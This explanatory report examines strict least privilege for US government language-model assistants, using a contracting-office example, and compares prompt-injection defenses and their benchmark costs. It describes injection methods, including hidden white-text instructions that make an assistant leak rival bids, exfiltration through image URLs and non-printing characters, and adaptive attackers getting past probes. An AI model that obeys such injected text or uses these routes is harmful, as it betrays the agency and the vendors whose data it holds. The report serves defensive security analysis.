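# What strict least privilege costs users of government language-model tools, and how it relates to shadow AI

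## What is strict least privilege for a language-model tool, and why do security officials want it?

A language-model tool is software in which a language model answers questions or carries out tasks, using the data and functions its developers have connected to it. US military and civilian agencies give such tools to staff for drafting, searching files and summarising documents. Some are agents, which take several steps by themselves and call other software, for example to run a search or send an email. One way to secure these tools is strict least privilege, in which the agency cuts a tool's access so far that an attacker who gains control of it can do little, and accepts that this also makes some legitimate work impossible. Officials are mainly concerned about prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as an email or a web page.

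### Instructions and data in one stream

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains how prompt injection works. A developer writes a prompt that describes the task, the software appends outside data, and the model receives both as a single string. In the paper's example, the developer's prompt is an instruction to act as a software engineer and fix the problems in a bug report, and the report is the outside data. Whoever writes the report can include a sentence that reads like part of the developer's prompt.

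The model processes the joined string by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, stresses that nothing inside the model separates data from instructions. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types commands in the database language SQL into a web form. Developers fixed it with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's input arrives, so the database never runs the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix does not carry over to language models because it depends on SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and training leads models to follow instructions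 wherever they appear.

Developers can still label the outside text, with delimiters or a warning that what follows is only data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that injections cannot be perfectly prevented in any model that represents instructions and data in the same way and has no enforced separation between them. The proof does not establish how often attacks must succeed, and it could fail to apply to a model with a different design. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tested such a design on two small research models, with separate streams for the developer's instructions, the user's input and the model's answer. These versions resisted injections better than single-stream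 versions with the same training data. The design may be the start of a fix, but it is not yet close to a product that an agency could buy.

### An assistant in a contracting office

Suppose a government contracting office has an assistant that reads vendors' emails, searches the contract files and drafts replies, or sends them if it has permission. The files hold competing bids and evaluators' notes. Much of this is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified US government information that law or policy requires agencies to protect. If the office belongs to the Defense Department (which now also calls itself the Department of War), the assistant may have to run in a cloud with an Impact Level 5 (IL5) authorization, the department's level for its most sensitive unclassified data, including CUI. IL5 applies to the cloud that hosts the tool and does not make the model less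 likely to follow an instruction in an email.

Now a vendor emails a routine question about a delivery date. The email also contains an instruction, hidden below the signature in white text on a white background, to find the other bids for this contract and put their prices in the reply. A contract specialist asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail. If the injection works, the assistant searches the files and sends the vendor the prices. It searches files and replies to email every day, so no individual step looks odd.

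The assistant's access determines what else the email could do. If the assistant can edit files, the email could get it to alter a vendor's record. If it can forward messages, it could send out a month of internal correspondence. Even an assistant that can only summarise might tell the specialist that this vendor's bid is the strongest. David C describes a similar trick, in which hidden text in a CV gets a candidate past an automated screen.

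The specialist may never find out about the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) explains that users tend to see only an agent's final response, where a well-made attack leaves no trace. The attacker also doesn't need to target a particular person. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 notes that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that follows the instructions in it.

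### Least privilege, ordinary and strict

The idea of limiting what a program can reach is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that if someone misuses a privilege, auditors have fewer programs to check. Levchenko's university course on computer security, *CSE 127* (2017), still taught the principle from a scan of the original page.

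For federal agencies, the same principle appears as control AC-6 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from NIST, the US standards institute. The control, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, allows only the access that assigned tasks require. It covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", such as the contracting assistant. A further clause, AC-6(8), stops software from running with higher privileges than the person who runs it. *Access Control*, from FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, applies that clause to all software except what the provider explicitly documents.

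Neither rule stops the leak in the example, because the contract specialist may open every bid and write to any vendor. An assistant with exactly the specialist's access satisfies AC-6(8), and arguably AC-6 as well, since answering vendors requires both the files and the mail. The hostile email exploits privileges that the job needs. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because the usual repairs for a confused deputy do not work on them.

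Security officials respond to this difficulty with strict least privilege, which restricts the tool so tightly that it loses access needed for some legitimate tasks. A common form is the read-only deployment, in which the tool can retrieve and summarise information but cannot change records, send messages or start actions. Officials may also cut its outside connections. By the 1975 definition, a tool restricted this way has too little privilege, because it lacks access it needs to do its job.

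Officials can also adopt strict least privilege without quite intending to. It is hard to list in advance everything a program will need, especially when its users' requests keep changing. Saltzer and Schroeder also held that access should depend on explicit permission, which encourages officials to permit too little when they are unsure. Their reason was that a mistake in such a system tends to block something, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a system that lists only what to forbid tends to let something through, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

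### How well models resist injection by themselves

Language models have become much better at rejecting prompt injections, but they are not reliable enough to make strict least privilege unnecessary. Dziemian and colleagues report a public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3 percent of the attempts succeeded. Every model let some through, from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

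Models from September 2026 do better on comparable attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of injections in third-party content in the company's own tests, up from an earlier 96.23 percent. On a harder benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan built from attacks in its contests, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Astra and 27.0 percent against its predecessor. Anthropic reports that, on a nearly identical set of attacks, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 1.0 percent of the time with 15 attempts and 0.1 percent with one.

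Even a low success rate matters when attackers can easily make many attempts. If each hostile email independently had a 0.1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of a thousand would work would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough estimate.

These benchmarks also replay prewritten attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security, and it reports a test with an attacker that learns. Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1 without extra safeguards, 57 percent of attempts succeeded, and the attacker got through at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on its probes, which inspect incoming text before the model acts on it, the success rate fell to 13 percent, but the attacker still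 got through at least once in 36 scenarios.

Those numbers come from a test in which the attacker had practised on the same scenarios, which an outsider writing to a contracting office could not do. A separate cybersecurity filter had also diverted many of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In a different test, of browsing with Anthropic's full safeguards on, no attack worked in any of 110 scenarios, although testers had developed those attacks against an earlier model. All these results describe the situation in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November.

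The best models can now fairly be called hard to fool, but an agency runs a whole product, with filters and fallback models, and a determined attacker could beat that product. Defences also have a poor record once attackers adapt to them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites 2025 work in which Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defences against injections and related attacks.

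### The argument for restriction

The contracting assistant has to read text from outsiders as part of its job, and nobody can promise that the model will reject every injection in that text. When an injection succeeds, the attacker can use any function the assistant has, and David C advises designers to picture the worst case as handing the attacker those functions directly. The agency cannot control what vendors write and can only partly control how the model responds, but it fully controls which functions the assistant has. If the assistant cannot send mail, no wording in an email can make it do so. The agency therefore removes functions until it can accept the worst case.

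This is why David C puts more weight on fixed rules outside the model than on keeping malicious text away from it. The post also repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022. The rule is that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, because a vendor may not read rival bids, an assistant that has just opened the vendor's email may not read them either.

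Dongol states a version of the argument as a theorem and gives a computer-checked proof. In this version, an agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted, and a monitor outside the model allows or denies each tool call. Dongol compares this agent with a hypothetical one that has the same plan and monitor but whose model never follows untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the hypothetical one would not also reveal.

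In one of Dongol's examples, an agent looks up its user's account number and then reads an email telling it to fetch a web address that contains the number. The fetch delivers the number to the attacker. If the monitor withdraws the fetching tool when the agent reads the email, the number doesn't leak. In general, the theorem shows that no plan will leak more than its twin if the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call, does so no later than the first untrusted read, and never gives the tools back. If the monitor withdraws them later, an injected call can get out first.

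The result assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker cannot time the agent's messages. It covers only leaks. It also does not apply to agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, since they have no fixed plan to compare with.

Dongol also states that a task that has to send a reply after reading an email becomes impossible once the monitor withdraws the sending tool. Answering vendors is such a task. The security criterion doesn't detect this loss, because the twin loses the same ability. Even a monitor that denied every call would pass, so someone has to measure separately whether the tool still does its job.

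### Who decides

In a US agency, the decision falls to the authorizing official, the senior official who accepts, on the agency's behalf, the residual risk of running a system, which is the security risk that remains after controls are in place. The official's formal permission is called an authority to operate (ATO), and it often carries conditions and an end date. David C tells risk owners that prompt injection will remain a residual risk whatever product they buy, and that a system that cannot tolerate this risk may be a poor use for a language model.

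Strict least privilege appeals to security officials because it reduces the risk they accept when they sign an ATO. If an official approves the contracting assistant with sending switched on, a vendor's email might one day extract a rival's prices. That risk is much lower with sending switched off.

Staff can respond to a strictly limited tool by turning to shadow AI, the use of AI tools or features for work without the organisation's approval, which the ATO does not cover. Another NIST control, AC-20, requires agencies either to set terms for handling their information on outside systems or to prohibit certain kinds of outside system. A specialist who pastes a vendor's email into a personal chatbot account is probably violating those terms. Saltzer and Schroeder could call a wrongly blocked request the safe kind of mistake because somebody would soon notice it. That depends on users reporting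 what the tool will not do, and a specialist with a commercial chatbot open in the next browser tab may not bother.

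## Which work can a restricted tool no longer do?

How much a restriction hinders the contract specialist depends on which functions the agency has removed and what the specialist wants done. For example, the specialist might ask the tool to find late deliveries, check what each contract says about lateness, and notify the vendors. Doing this by hand takes seven steps. The specialist gathers the delivery records and contracts, picks out the late deliveries, checks the terms, writes the notices, puts each one in an email to the right contact, sends the emails, and records in each contract file that a notice went out.

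### Six levels of access

An agency can give the assistant anything from a bare chat window to free use of every system. The table below simplifies this range into six levels, each of which includes everything in the rows above it. Some software uses fewer levels. *Agentao* (2026) describes an agent framework with four modes: read-only, edits within one project, full access, and planning without acting.

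| Level of access | What the assistant takes over | Steps left to the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Wording the notices | 6 |
| Uploaded files | Picking out late deliveries and checking the terms | 4 |
| Read-only search of agency records | Gathering the records and contracts | 3 |
| Drafts that a person sends | Putting each notice in an addressed email | 2 |
| Limited writing to records | Noting each notice in the contract file | 1 |
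| Free action across systems | Sending the emails | 0 |

With chat only, the assistant can work only with what the specialist enters. It can explain a clause, reword a letter or produce a standard notice with blanks for the names and dates. Outsiders' text gets in only if the specialist pastes it, and the likely harm if that text is malicious is a bad answer. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that users can accidentally copy such text from an attacker's website.

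Uploaded files let the assistant compare two versions of a contract or check an invoice against a price list, but they also expose it to text that vendors wrote. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an injected instruction that makes an agent report an invoice total of $50 when the invoice shows $500. In the contracting office, a hidden line in a vendor's shipping report could make the assistant count a late delivery as on time, so the vendor would never receive a notice. The attack can reach only the material in that conversation.

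Once the assistant can search agency records, staff can ask questions that span the office's files, such as which vendors have been late twice this year. An injection can then reach everything the assistant can search, including rival bids. The assistant cannot email those bids to anyone, so the attacker needs another way to get them out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point to one in how the answer is displayed. If the chat window loads images from the web, hostile text can make the assistant include an image whose web address contains the stolen prices. The specialist's browser then requests the image, which sends the prices to the attacker's server without anyone clicking. An agency can close this route by blocking outside images.

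Misleading answers are harder to stop. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* points out that controls on an agent's actions don't stop an injection that changes only the agent's text. CaMeL, a 2025 defense in which the model writes a program before it reads any outside data, explicitly does not aim to stop such attacks. A read-only deployment therefore keeps an injection from altering the records and makes theft harder, but the specialist can still get a false answer and act on it.

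When the assistant can save drafts, it can prepare a morning's replies for the specialist to check and send. The specialist will probably catch a wrong recipient or a paragraph of rival prices, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that data encoded in non-printing characters could get past even a vigilant user.

An assistant allowed to make certain entries in the records can also log correspondence and update delivery dates. The harm from an injection can then outlast the conversation. If a vendor's email gets the assistant to record an extension that nobody granted, next month's search for late deliveries will omit that vendor, and colleagues will have little reason to doubt the entry. If the assistant can act freely, it can complete the whole request and follow up with vendors who don't answer, but a vendor's email can again get it to reveal competitors' prices.

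The step counts don't measure how long each step takes. With forty late deliveries, collecting forty contracts by hand is likely to take much longer than sending forty finished drafts. For this request, read-only search may save most of the time that an assistant free to act would save, so the case for letting the assistant send the drafts looks weak. But if the specialist wants the assistant to acknowledge every vendor's email as it arrives, sending is most of the job, and a read-only assistant is of little use.

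### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Someone can at least list the steps of the delivery request beforehand. But if a supervisor forwards a document and the specialist types "do what the attached tasking says", nobody can list the steps until the assistant has opened the document. It might ask for a list of late deliveries, a corrected date in a record or a letter to one vendor. In *ARGUS*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a task context-dependent if the correct next action depends on what the agent reads while it works. Their similar example is "do what Alice asked in her email", and they observe that an agent that treats the email purely as data has nothing to do.

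This is a problem for agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, as the agent in Dongol's theorem does. What they read afterwards can fill in details, such as a vendor's address, but cannot add an action.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if at least one sequence of actions, ending in a reply to the user, would complete it in every state in which the agent might find the records and mailboxes. Otherwise, the task is data-dependent. If a defense makes the agent fix its plan before reading the data, the agent has to use the same sequence in every state, so any plan it picks for a data-dependent task will fail in at least one of them. A better model doesn't help, because the agent still has to choose its plan before it has the information it needs.

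Their example is a request to read the last three emails and, if one of them contains a meeting request, create a calendar event. A plan that includes the calendar step creates an event even when nobody asked for a meeting, while a plan without it fails to create one when somebody did.

The planner could write this plan with a condition, "if there is a request, create the event", but the agent then has to let untrusted text decide which branch it takes. Costa and colleagues allow this in a controlled form: an isolated model reads the emails and passes back only a yes or no. This works when somebody has foreseen the question, but not for the attached tasking, where the possible instructions are open-ended.

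*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) explains why a designer cannot easily get around this in systems where one program plans a task and several agents carry it out. The designer could try to anticipate and permit everything that might become necessary, but the rules would then be too loose to be of much use. Or the system could write new rules after each step, based on what the agents have returned so far, but then a hostile output could influence the rules meant to contain it.

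Other defenses let the model change its plan but try to make it ignore any instruction it finds in outside text. These also prevent some work, because many such instructions are harmless and necessary. *RAISED* (2026) describes a web page that asks the user to enter a code sent to their inbox. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, mention a checkout page with the prompt "Please log in first". They add that the same words may be trustworthy in a site's official interface but not in a customer review, so a filter based only on wording cannot distinguish good instructions from bad ones.

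There is some disagreement about how often these limits matter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email and calendar assistant will rarely need untrusted data to determine its actions or their order, so planning first would do little to limit it in most uses. In one of their examples, a user asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators about a holiday. The plan needs room for an unknown number of recipients but no new kinds of action. The delivery request is mostly similar, since the assistant fetches the contract for each late delivery and writes to the contact it names. But if one contract gives vendors extra time when they have warned the office in writing, the assistant should search the mail for a warning, and it can't add that search if the plan didn't allow for it. *IPIGuard* (2025) identifies the same weakness in plans that forbid every new tool call once work has begun.

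Costa and colleagues provide some evidence from tests on how common these tasks are. They sorted the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated jobs for agents. In its office suite, which covers email and calendars, only 5 percent of tasks were data-dependent, compared with 43.8 percent in banking and 42.9 percent in the messaging program Slack. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. So Beurer-Kellner and colleagues may well be right about ordinary email, but an office that receives much of its work as written instructions would look more like the banking suite.

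A read-only tool with no fixed plan can open the tasking, follow a reference to an amendment, search for the amendment and report what it finds, all without knowing the steps in advance. It fails only when the tasking requires it to change something or send a message. If an agency makes its tool read-only and also fixes the plan, the tool can't do that work either, nor can it do work whose steps depend on what it reads along the way.

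### How many defenses allow such tasks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the broadest count in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. They collected 78 papers up to 20 October 2025, 37 on attacks and 41 on defenses, and classified each defense by whether an agent using it can still do context-dependent tasks, which they call its utility cost. They report that 34 of the 41 defenses rule out such tasks because they accept instructions only from the user's prompt.

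The restrictions look somewhat milder in the paper's table, which marks about 28 defenses as suitable only for static tasks, meaning those the prompt specifies completely. Five more can handle context-dependent tasks with a person's help, and seven or eight can do so unaided. The figure of 34 evidently includes the five that need help. So about two-thirds of the defenses exclude context-dependent tasks, and roughly one in eight needs human help with them. This difference matters to an agency because a tool that sometimes stops to ask a contract specialist is much more useful than one that cannot do the task at all.

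The defenses that can handle context-dependent tasks without a person's help all control the agent's actions, rather than filtering text or retraining the model. But the survey classifies defenses mostly by their design, and a defense designed to allow a task may still perform badly on it. The survey's table lists Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do, as able to handle context-dependent tasks unaided. In the survey's own tests, it completed fewer than 30 percent of them. Those tests used only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current products.

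The survey's idea of a context-dependent task is also broad. It lists five types, which in the contracting office might look like this:

- using the particular search tool that the specialist names for the next step
- copying a vendor's address from a contract into an email
- sending a notice only if a delivery is more than ten days late
- working out which vendor has the most late deliveries
- following the instructions in an attached tasking

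A fixed plan can handle copying an address, because the address only fills a blank, but it can't handle the tasking, where the steps depend on what the text says. A defense that "cannot support context-dependent tasks" might therefore rule out a great deal of an office's work or not very much, depending on how much of that work is context-dependent.

Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they write that all five existing benchmarks they reviewed, including AgentDojo, contain only direct tasks. Li and colleagues count 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing the agent to plan as it goes, and the percentages in Costa and colleagues' classification work out to about 20 tasks. AgentDojo also asks the agent to pay a bill after reading the amount from a file, which fits Wang and colleagues' own description of a task in which the agent copies a value from something it has read. Their underlying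 complaint is still reasonable, since a benchmark with few tasks of these kinds will understate how much work a restrictive defense prevents.

### Four kinds of loss

When the assistant lacks a function, or its plan cannot cover what a document requires, the assistant cannot do the task, but the office usually still can. The specialist can send the notices by hand, so the agency loses time. Work disappears altogether only where nobody would do it without the tool, such as checking every open delivery against its contract every week.

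Tasks the assistant can still do also take longer when each action has to pass a check. Task Shield, which uses a second model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, took about three times as long as an unprotected agent in Wang and colleagues' tests. Progent finished sooner than the unprotected agent, but the survey attributes this to Progent refusing early and leaving the work undone.

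When untrusted text has to lead to an action, the usual compromise is to ask the user for approval, which interrupts the task. If an email asks for a meeting, for example, the agent prepares the event and the user approves it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a light burden for someone at a desktop computer, who expects to look over an outgoing email anyway, and a heavier one for someone using a voice interface. The burden grows with the number of requests. If forty notices each needed one approval to send and another to log, the user would be interrupted eighty times.

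People stop reading approval requests when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and some users had chosen this setting to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge what the action would do. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how common the habit is among all users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell agents, described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability when they responded to a US government consultation.

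An agency can reduce permission prompts by letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84 percent. The contracting office would probably see a smaller reduction, because a notice to a vendor has to leave the sandbox.

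The remaining loss is a worse answer when the assistant lacks some of the data. If it can search the contract files but not email, it will list a delivery as late even when the vendor's approved extension is in someone's inbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a related effect in an agent that answers questions from a database. One way to protect the agent is to keep query results away from its model, so that the model can't follow instructions stored in the database. The agent can still run a query and chart the results, but it can no longer judge whether they are enough to answer the question.

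Costa and colleagues found a case of this in their own tests. The task was to change a user's bank password if there had been a suspicious transaction. Their defense hid the transactions' subject lines from the model, because an outsider could have written them, but left the dates and amounts visible. The model classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without checking what the payment was for. The benchmark scored this as a success. A user is unlikely to report such a loss, because the task looks finished and nothing shows that data was missing.

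## How much usefulness do restrictive defenses cost in controlled tests?

Researchers measure how much usefulness a defense removes by counting how many of the same tasks an agent completes with and without it. Published losses range from almost no tasks to every task in the test. Much of this variation comes from the choice of tasks and models and from how testers installed each defense, so a figure from one test can be badly wrong for an agency whose work is different.

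### What the tests count

The tests report up to four numbers. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the same share when the data it reads contains injections. The attack success rate is the share of injection attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The token count is the total amount of text the models read and write during a task, which roughly tracks the cost of running it.

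Any of these measures is easy to misread alone. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. A defended agent can score higher than an undefended one on utility under attack, because a hijacked agent may drop the user's task. For an office that rarely receives hostile email, utility without attacks better reflects how useful the agent is on an ordinary day.

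Most developers of these defenses test them on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates Slack, a travel agency, a bank, and an office workspace with email, a calendar and a cloud drive. Each setting has invented data and a set of tools the agent can call. The 97 user tasks include counting the day's appointments, and the 27 attacker goals include sending a security code to an outside address. Testers pair each user task with each attacker goal from the same setting, which gave 629 cases in the first version. They plant the injection in data that the agent will read while doing the user's task.

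A short program then checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated mailbox or bank account before and after the task, and records a pass or a fail. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. There is no partial credit, so an agent that finds the right hotel but fails to book it scores the same as one that does nothing. With 97 tasks, each is worth about one percentage point, so a gap of a few points between two defenses on a single model could easily be due to chance.

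The undefended score also matters, because even the best models of 2024 solved fewer than 66 percent of the tasks without any attack. A fall from 60 percent to 45 percent is a loss of 15 percentage points, or a quarter of the undefended score, and papers quote both kinds of figure.

### How CaMeL and Progent restrict an agent

CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before any outside text can influence it. Suppose the contract specialist asks it to look up a vendor's contract and email the delivery date to the contact named there. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes a process that would run like this:

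1. A planning model sees only the specialist's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the contract, extract the date and address, send the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the contract's text, a second, quarantined model reads the text and returns the value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
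5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or denies the call.

A hidden line in the contract cannot add a step to this plan, but it could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of the vendor's. To prevent this, a policy can use the labels to block messages to an address that came from an untrusted source. It can also block sending data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

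CaMeL's developers reported a modest loss of usefulness in 2025. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, their agent solved 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84 percent without the defense, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the injection attacks that CaMeL aims to stop succeeded.

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent choose each step as it goes but checks every tool call against a policy. The policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. One rule might allow the email tool only when the recipient is a particular vendor. Code blocks any call that no rule allows, and the agent gets an error message that suggests trying another way.

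A language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone and can propose a new one after the agent reads something. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy would permit any call that the old one blocked. If not, Progent adopts the new policy automatically. Otherwise, somebody has to approve it, unless the user has told Progent to approve or refuse all such requests.

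In the attached tasking example, the first policy might allow the agent only to open the document. If the tasking asks for a letter to a vendor, the model proposes adding the email tool, and the specialist approves. A malicious document can prompt the same proposal, so the defense depends heavily on the specialist's judgment. Approval requests need not be frequent. In AgentDojo, only 6 percent of policy updates required approval.

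With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent and left utility roughly unchanged, even though the testers had it approve every expansion of the policy automatically. When the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, the rate was 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Shi and colleagues note that Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs.

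Two other defenses fall between these designs. IPIGuard plans a graph of tool calls before the agent reads any results. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a plan but lets the agent depart from it. It allows unplanned calls that only read data, and uses a model to check whether an unplanned change or message fits the user's request. It also removes instructions from what the agent has read if they conflict with the request. With GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT cut attack success on AgentDojo from 30.7 percent to 1.4 percent.

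### CapLite and the trade on small models

All of these developers tested their own defenses, mainly on large commercial models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, November 2026) reports a broader comparison, which ran AgentDojo on 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thirteen had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware, and the other two had 32 and 35 billion. In each run, the agent's own model also had to write the program, policy or plan meant to protect it.

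Their own defense, CapLite, takes that job away from the model. Fixed rules use tool names and documentation to separate tools that only read from tools that change or send something. A planner that sees only the user's request then lists the changes the agent may make and the messages it may send. The agent can still look things up, but code rejects any change or message that is not on the list, or whose recipient, amount or target does not appear in the request.

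CapLite can send a message to a vendor if the specialist types the address into the request. When the specialist asks it to notify every late vendor, CapLite has to stop and ask, because the addresses appear only in the contracts. Nobody was there to answer in the test, and Xu and colleagues counted each such stop as a failure.

| Defense | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
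|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

The defenses that kept more utility also let through more attacks. Progent ranked highest on both, followed by IPIGuard and then DRIFT. CaMeL and CapLite stopped all or nearly all attacks, but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent when there was no attack. Even Progent lost about a quarter of the tasks the undefended agent could do.

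Some of this loss occurred because the models were poor at writing the programs and policies that the defenses rely on. With 8 of the 15 models, more than 15 percent of CaMeL's attempts had no program that would run. With Granite-4.2-8B, 68 percent had none. This helps explain why CaMeL reduced usefulness by about 35 percentage points here and only 7 with o3. Progent's policies were too strict in some cases and too loose in others. They blocked 25 to 77 percent of the changes and messages that agents attempted under attack, depending on the model, but still let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models.

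An experiment with CapLite shows more cleanly how much one restriction reduces usefulness. On eight of the models, Xu and colleagues switched off the code that checks each action against the request. Utility without attacks rose from 25.6 to 31.2 percent, and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded where none had before. The undefended agent completed 47.2 percent of tasks on these models, so the check accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap between the defended and undefended agents. The rest comes largely from CapLite's planning, which often left out a necessary action. Small models plan badly, but CapLite's plans also cannot repeat a step or choose between steps based on what the agent finds, which would limit better models too.

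Each defense also did far better or worse on some models than its average. On the largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, DRIFT completed 77.3 percent of tasks under attack, almost the same as the undefended agent's 77.9 percent, and cut successful attacks from 211 to 17. It beat Progent on both measures, although it still completed 15 points fewer tasks than the undefended agent when there was no attack. On four smaller models, no attacks succeeded against DRIFT, but only because it completed fewer than 10 percent of tasks under attack. These designs therefore trade usefulness for security on average, but a particular pairing of model and defense can avoid that trade.

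### Why Progent did so much worse elsewhere

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from October, found a much worse trade-off. Its agents do 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, setting up software and organising files, by typing commands into a computer terminal. The injections are in files, settings and the terminal's output. With Progent in place, three of the four models with utility data lost between 64 and 75 percent of the tasks they could otherwise do. GPT-4o-mini, for example, fell from completing 54.0 percent of tasks to 17.0 percent. The fourth, Qwen2.5-14B, lost only about a tenth.

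Despite this loss of usefulness, Progent did not clearly improve security. For four of the five models in the security test, the attack success rates with and without it were too close to tell apart. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 6.5 to 27.1 percent with Progent. This increase is hard to interpret because, in the benchmark's main results, a spending limit had cut many of Sonnet's runs short and made it look safer than it was.

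Progent's rules suit tools with a narrow purpose. AgentDojo's bank has a separate tool for sending money to a named recipient, so a rule can allow one payment and block another. In a terminal, the same command can edit a file for the user or for an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had to write their own version of Progent, which breaks each command into parts and checks them against a list based on the task. They limit their conclusion to this version. Such a list could plausibly block unusual commands that the task needs while also permitting the small file edits requested in many of INFUSE's attacks.

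The scoring also differs. AgentDojo counts an attack only if it achieves its goal, whereas INFUSE's main score counts any run in which the injection changed what the agent did. GPT-4o-mini judges this from a record of the run. When people labelled a sample of 219 runs, which included extra hard cases, GPT-4o-mini had missed 40 percent of the runs they considered compromised. The test might therefore have failed to detect a modest effect of Progent on security.

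Li and colleagues found an equally large loss in AgentDyn, which uses ordinary tools for shopping, email and managing software projects, so the terminal cannot be the whole explanation. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works, and they take 7.1 steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agent completed 53.3 percent of the tasks undefended, 30.0 percent with DRIFT, 6.7 percent with Progent and none with CaMeL. CaMeL also scored zero with the three other models in the main comparison, as one would expect of a defense that cannot add steps after reading. But here the restrictions did provide security, with Progent cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 37.8 to 1.7 percent.

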